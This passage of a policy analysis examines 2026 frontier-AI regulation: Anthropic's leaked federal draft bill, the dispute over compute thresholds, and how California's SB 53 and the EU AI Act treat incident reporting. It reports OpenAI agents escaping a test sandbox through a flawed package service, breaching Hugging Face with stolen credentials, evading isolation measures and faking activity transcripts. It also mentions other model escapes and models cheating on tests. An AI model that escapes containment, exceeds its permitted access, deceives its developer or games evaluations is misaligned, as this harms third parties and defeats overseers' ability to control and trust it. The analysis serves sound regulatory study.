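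The draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator and have outside evaluators examine the largest developers' models every 180 days. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

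Safety advocates mostly attacked this procedure and paid little attention to the compute threshold. Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a suspension might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the campaign group Encode, complained that the draft did not also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He said it had made him "viscerally angry".

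The Chinese business journalist 陈 (2026) observed in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* that no publicly known AI incident had been serious enough to meet the conditions. The bar is therefore high, but a court would judge what a model was about to do, and a minor incident could be evidence of a much larger danger.

The advocates had three further complaints:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
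- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another Act of Congress.
- The draft would override state laws on disclosure, incident reports and evaluation, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The last complaint is the most damaging by the standard in Anthropic's own framework, which said Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a rigorous federal regime. The draft would override them while leaving evaluators without licences or federal standards. Hashim did credit the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on security and on failures to contain a model.

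Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino conceded the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The new text would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino defended a demanding test for suspending models because the government might abuse that power, but agreed that the test must not be so strict that the power was never used.

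Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted Cimino's reply at length and was not satisfied. He argued that officials should be able to suspend a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone. The "risk thresholds" that Cimino offered to re-examine were the figures for deaths and damage, not the 10^25 figure.

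### David Sacks and the 10^25 threshold

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked that figure. He had already dismissed much of the concern about AI as "becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). On 17 October, the day after the leak, he wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

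Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarises Sacks's argument. He argues that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, 100 times the proposed threshold, so the rules would reach developers of much less capable models. He also argues that the cost of complying would burden small companies more than rich ones such as Anthropic.

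Whether he is right about start-ups depends on the company test, and here the framework and the draft differ:

| Proposal | Compute threshold | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, for any duties |
| Leaked draft, lower tier | 10^25 operations | None |
| Leaked draft, upper tier | 10^25 operations | More than $500 million in revenue |
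| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | 10^26 operations | None |

The objection fails against the framework, which would cover nowhere near most of Silicon Valley. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would have no duties, however much compute it used. Chen counted only five companies that met both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That count may be slightly low, since Epoch AI had found about a dozen developers with models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and some of the others may spend more than $1 billion a year.

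Sacks has a better case against the draft. According to Rijo, it would define a "frontier developer" as anyone who had trained or begun training a model using more than 10^25 operations, with no minimum revenue. That is a wider group than the framework covers, although Anthropic presented the draft as the framework in legal form. Rijo says the expensive duties, such as publishing safety plans and paying outside evaluators, would fall on the biggest laboratories. A start-up in the lower tier would probably have much lighter duties, but the law would still cover it, and a later Congress could add more.

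His word "eventually" also has some basis. If prices keep falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the compute for a run of 10^25 FLOP will cost about $1 million in 2030, which many start-ups could afford. But most start-ups build on other companies' models rather than training large ones from scratch. Their coverage would depend largely on whether the final text keeps California's condition that a developer must itself use enough compute to cross the threshold. Without it, a company that fine-tuned a large open model might count as a frontier developer after a very small training run.

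The hundredfold gap is weaker evidence than Sacks suggests. A law meant to cover only the most advanced models should have a threshold near 10^27, but Anthropic's stated aim is to cover models capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a model can remain that dangerous after better ones are released. Neither side has shown that dangerous abilities begin at 10^25, and the distance from the leading models can't show whether they do.

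Anthropic does not appear to have answered Sacks directly on the threshold. The obvious answer is to apply its framework's company test to every duty. That would exempt small developers from the bill entirely, but a small laboratory that trained a dangerous model would not have to report anything. A threshold nearer the frontier, which Sacks prefers, would exempt the same laboratory, along with many of the smaller models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell.

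## What the thresholds caught and missed by late 2026

California's SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, took effect on 1 January 2026. By late 2026, Anthropic had trained most of that year's new models with less compute than the threshold, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in an attack that state officials did not consider reportable.

### Models on each side of 10^26

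In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which implies a doubling roughly every 13 months. The Center for Data Innovation argues from this projection that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover about 200.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders could hardly have determined this themselves. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26, but the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold, to 4.7 × 10^27.

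McCandlish's statement suggests that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations may be growing more slowly than Epoch AI projected, at least at one leading company. It isn't enough to show that the projection is wrong, because the projection covers every developer and SB 53 doesn't require any of them to publish their training compute.

SB 53's main duties concern only models above the threshold, so Anthropic does not have to publish a risk summary with one of its smaller Claude models or report an incident that involves only such a model. It can publish the information voluntarily, as leading developers generally do, but voluntary practices can lapse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their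 Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

A single threshold can be too low and too high at once, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. Suppose one company trains a mediocre model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A rival whose methods are three times as efficient uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model that the first company would need 1.8 × 10^26 to match. SB 53 covers only the weaker model. Raising the threshold to 10^27, roughly David Sacks's estimate of the compute used to train today's leading models, would exempt both. Lowering it to 10^25, as Anthropic proposed in June, would cover both, along with many models less capable than either.

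The Center for Data Innovation calls the unnecessary coverage a "compliance tax". The burden is smaller than the number of covered models suggests, because one company may own many of them and SB 53 imposes its expensive duties only on large developers.

The Center lists four ways to get a capable model without a large training run: distillation; quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision; pruning, which removes the less useful parameters; and sparse upcycling, which turns a trained dense model into a mixture-of-experts model. Only distillation clearly takes a model below California's threshold, because SB 53 counts the original training run together with later changes. If a developer prunes a model it trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the smaller version's total is still at least that high.

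### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only connection to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

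Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

More details had emerged by October. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack. The agents got around the measures meant to isolate them from one another, and some faked the transcripts of their activity. The attack came mainly from an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face.

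### Why California required no report

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in identical words, with four categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the attack against each of them. Three categories apply only after deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and the attack caused none. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. It has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

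- **Deception of the developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked transcripts make this condition much easier to establish.
- **Conduct outside a test designed to produce it.** KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking in a closed environment, and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
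- **A materially increased risk of catastrophe.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was limited, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk to some degree.

State officials concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). They were referring to the legal test for an incident. Based on what is publicly known, the law's 10^26 compute threshold did not exclude the attack.

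SB 53 requires reports only about incidents that involve a frontier model. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* notes that public data doesn't show whether the internal model took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it took fewer and had acted alone, SB 53 would have required no report, however much damage it did.

Senator Wiener told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have covered no additional models, so any advantage would have come from its stricter duties.

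A report under SB 53 might not have told officials much anyway. According to LawAI, a developer need only state when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the model was in use inside the company, and then describe it briefly. OpenAI disclosed more in its voluntary announcement. Other incidents also did not trigger SB 53, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The day before its announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

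### The same attack under the EU AI Act

OpenAI did report the attack to the European Commission's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required this, but only if officials and courts read it with its purpose in mind. The Act tells developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", which it defines by their results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
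- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. The attack could plausibly count only as harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

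The Commission had addressed this gap in its 2025 guidelines, which extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same, but neither document binds a court. The guidelines mention a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment, which supports Bastians and Herbosch's view that the model can be the attacker as well as the target.

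It is harder to say whether the Act applied to these models at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch answer that GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market by the time the agents compromised Hugging Face. The reporting duty covers incidents that a model causes indirectly, so Sol's involvement was enough to trigger it. A useful report also had to describe the internal model. This argument works for the July attack because a released model took part. If the internal model had acted alone, Küsters would have the stronger case.

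| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 FLOP for the presumption of systemic risk |
| Unreleased models | Covered, at least in internal use | Disputed unless a released model is involved |
| Incidents without physical harm | Only deception that materially raises the risk of catastrophe | Serious cybersecurity breaches, in the Commission's interpretation |
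| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Five days for a cybersecurity breach, under the code of practice |
| Outcome for the July attack | State officials considered no report due | OpenAI reported it to the AI Office |

The EU's lower compute threshold is less likely to exclude a model. An internal model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would fall outside SB 53 but would exceed the EU threshold. In the EU, the rules on market release and the meaning of "serious" are uncertain, which leaves companies a good deal of discretion.

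In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported its agents' June breach of an Australian government health portal. It did file a report about agents that hijacked a German wiki, although they stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

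Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to confirm that attacks by a model count, and to clarify whether near misses do. They would also extend reporting to purely internal models that have a substantial effect within the EU, though they doubt the present Act allows this. Another option is to shield companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. That would encourage companies to report borderline cases, but it would do little about incidents they had decided to conceal.

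### Rewriting the reporting duty

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement closely matches the Hugging Face attack but would cover little else. It would probably not apply to the model that escaped and posted to GitHub, or to the theft of OpenAI's own model weights. The proposal would also keep the 10^26 threshold, because the duty would apply only to frontier models.

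LawAI proposed much broader changes. Developers would have to report certain events whether or not anyone was harmed:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their theft or alteration;
- a model getting around its developer's controls;
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously;
- damage to critical infrastructure.

A company can observe these events, so it wouldn't have to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased before reporting them. The drawback is the number of reports it would have to file. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and some of that cheating could count as getting around a developer's controls. Arnold and Llerena's suggestion to group less urgent events into periodic reports would help, leaving immediate notice for attacks on outsiders and thefts of weights.

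LawAI would also require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training, regardless of the compute used to train them. If a distilled model trained with 10^25 operations attacked a hospital's network, its developer would have to report the incident if it had also trained a model above 10^26. This would restore some of the coverage of SB 53's July 2025 text, which applied to a large developer's models of any size. The law would still not cover a company whose models all stayed below 10^26.

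California can also get information without a reporting requirement. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But officials can investigate only what they know about, and in July they relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI to make the attack public.

### California's review of November 2026

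In September, Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws through *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cites attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, and AI agents that had defeated their developers' security. The state's Government Operations Agency published the review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

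The governor's summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out the main recommendations:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would also need independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and have independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models.
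- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

The review's proposals go far beyond SB 53. Even SB 1047 would only have required developers to be able to shut down their models, whereas the proposals would let the state order a shutdown. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

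If standards applied to "all AI companies", the threshold would no longer decide which companies have any duties. Read literally, the standards would also require independent testing at every stage for a start-up's small invoice-sorting model. The governor's summary elsewhere refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so the heavier duties may be meant for fewer developers. A bill would then have to define "powerful", and the legislature would again have to choose between compute, capability and company size, as it did with SB 53.

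### Technical standards or thresholds

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, argued over this choice in June, a month before the attack. Achiam faulted safety advocates for pursuing compute thresholds instead of technical standards. Shavit defended the thresholds because they protect smaller models from regulation.

The Hugging Face attack supports Achiam's view of priorities. OpenAI's sandbox failed because a service inside it had an exploitable flaw. A standard for isolating models during hacking tests might have prevented the attack, but a different compute threshold would not have changed how OpenAI ran its test. Safety groups spent years defending the 10^26 threshold in state after state, while the legal definition of an incident ended up too narrow to cover this attack, one of the clearest cases so far of the danger they had warned about.

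But a standard doesn't determine who has to follow it. Strict containment rules make sense for a company testing 1,200 agents with their safeguards removed, but they would waste the money of a university group training a small translation model. Shavit's argument addresses this problem, and it matters more as the duties grow heavier. It is weaker for simple incident reports, which cost a small developer almost nothing until something goes wrong. A law could therefore require incident reports from many companies and independent testing from only a few.

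*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. It appeared eight days before the state's review. The review would have the state set the baseline, whereas the Carnegie report describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. The report agrees with the review that California needs fuller reports on serious incidents and better ways to evaluate models. It also regards SB 53 as a source of evidence for later laws, but that evidence will be limited if most of a leading company's new models fall below the threshold. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. Both companies have a stake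 in which companies the law covers.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to take the job of defining frontier models away from the states and give it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models in partnership with their developers. That body would define frontier models by the capabilities that create catastrophic risks, consult companies, and update the definition regularly. There would then be no reason to exempt a dangerous model merely because its developer trained it efficiently, and the states' definitions would not diverge.

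A capability-based definition takes effect after someone has measured the capability, but in the July attack, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test meant to measure it. Duties to contain a model would therefore have to begin before such a test, when the developer has only a forecast of what the model can do, perhaps results from earlier versions, and a fairly accurate count of the operations used to train it.
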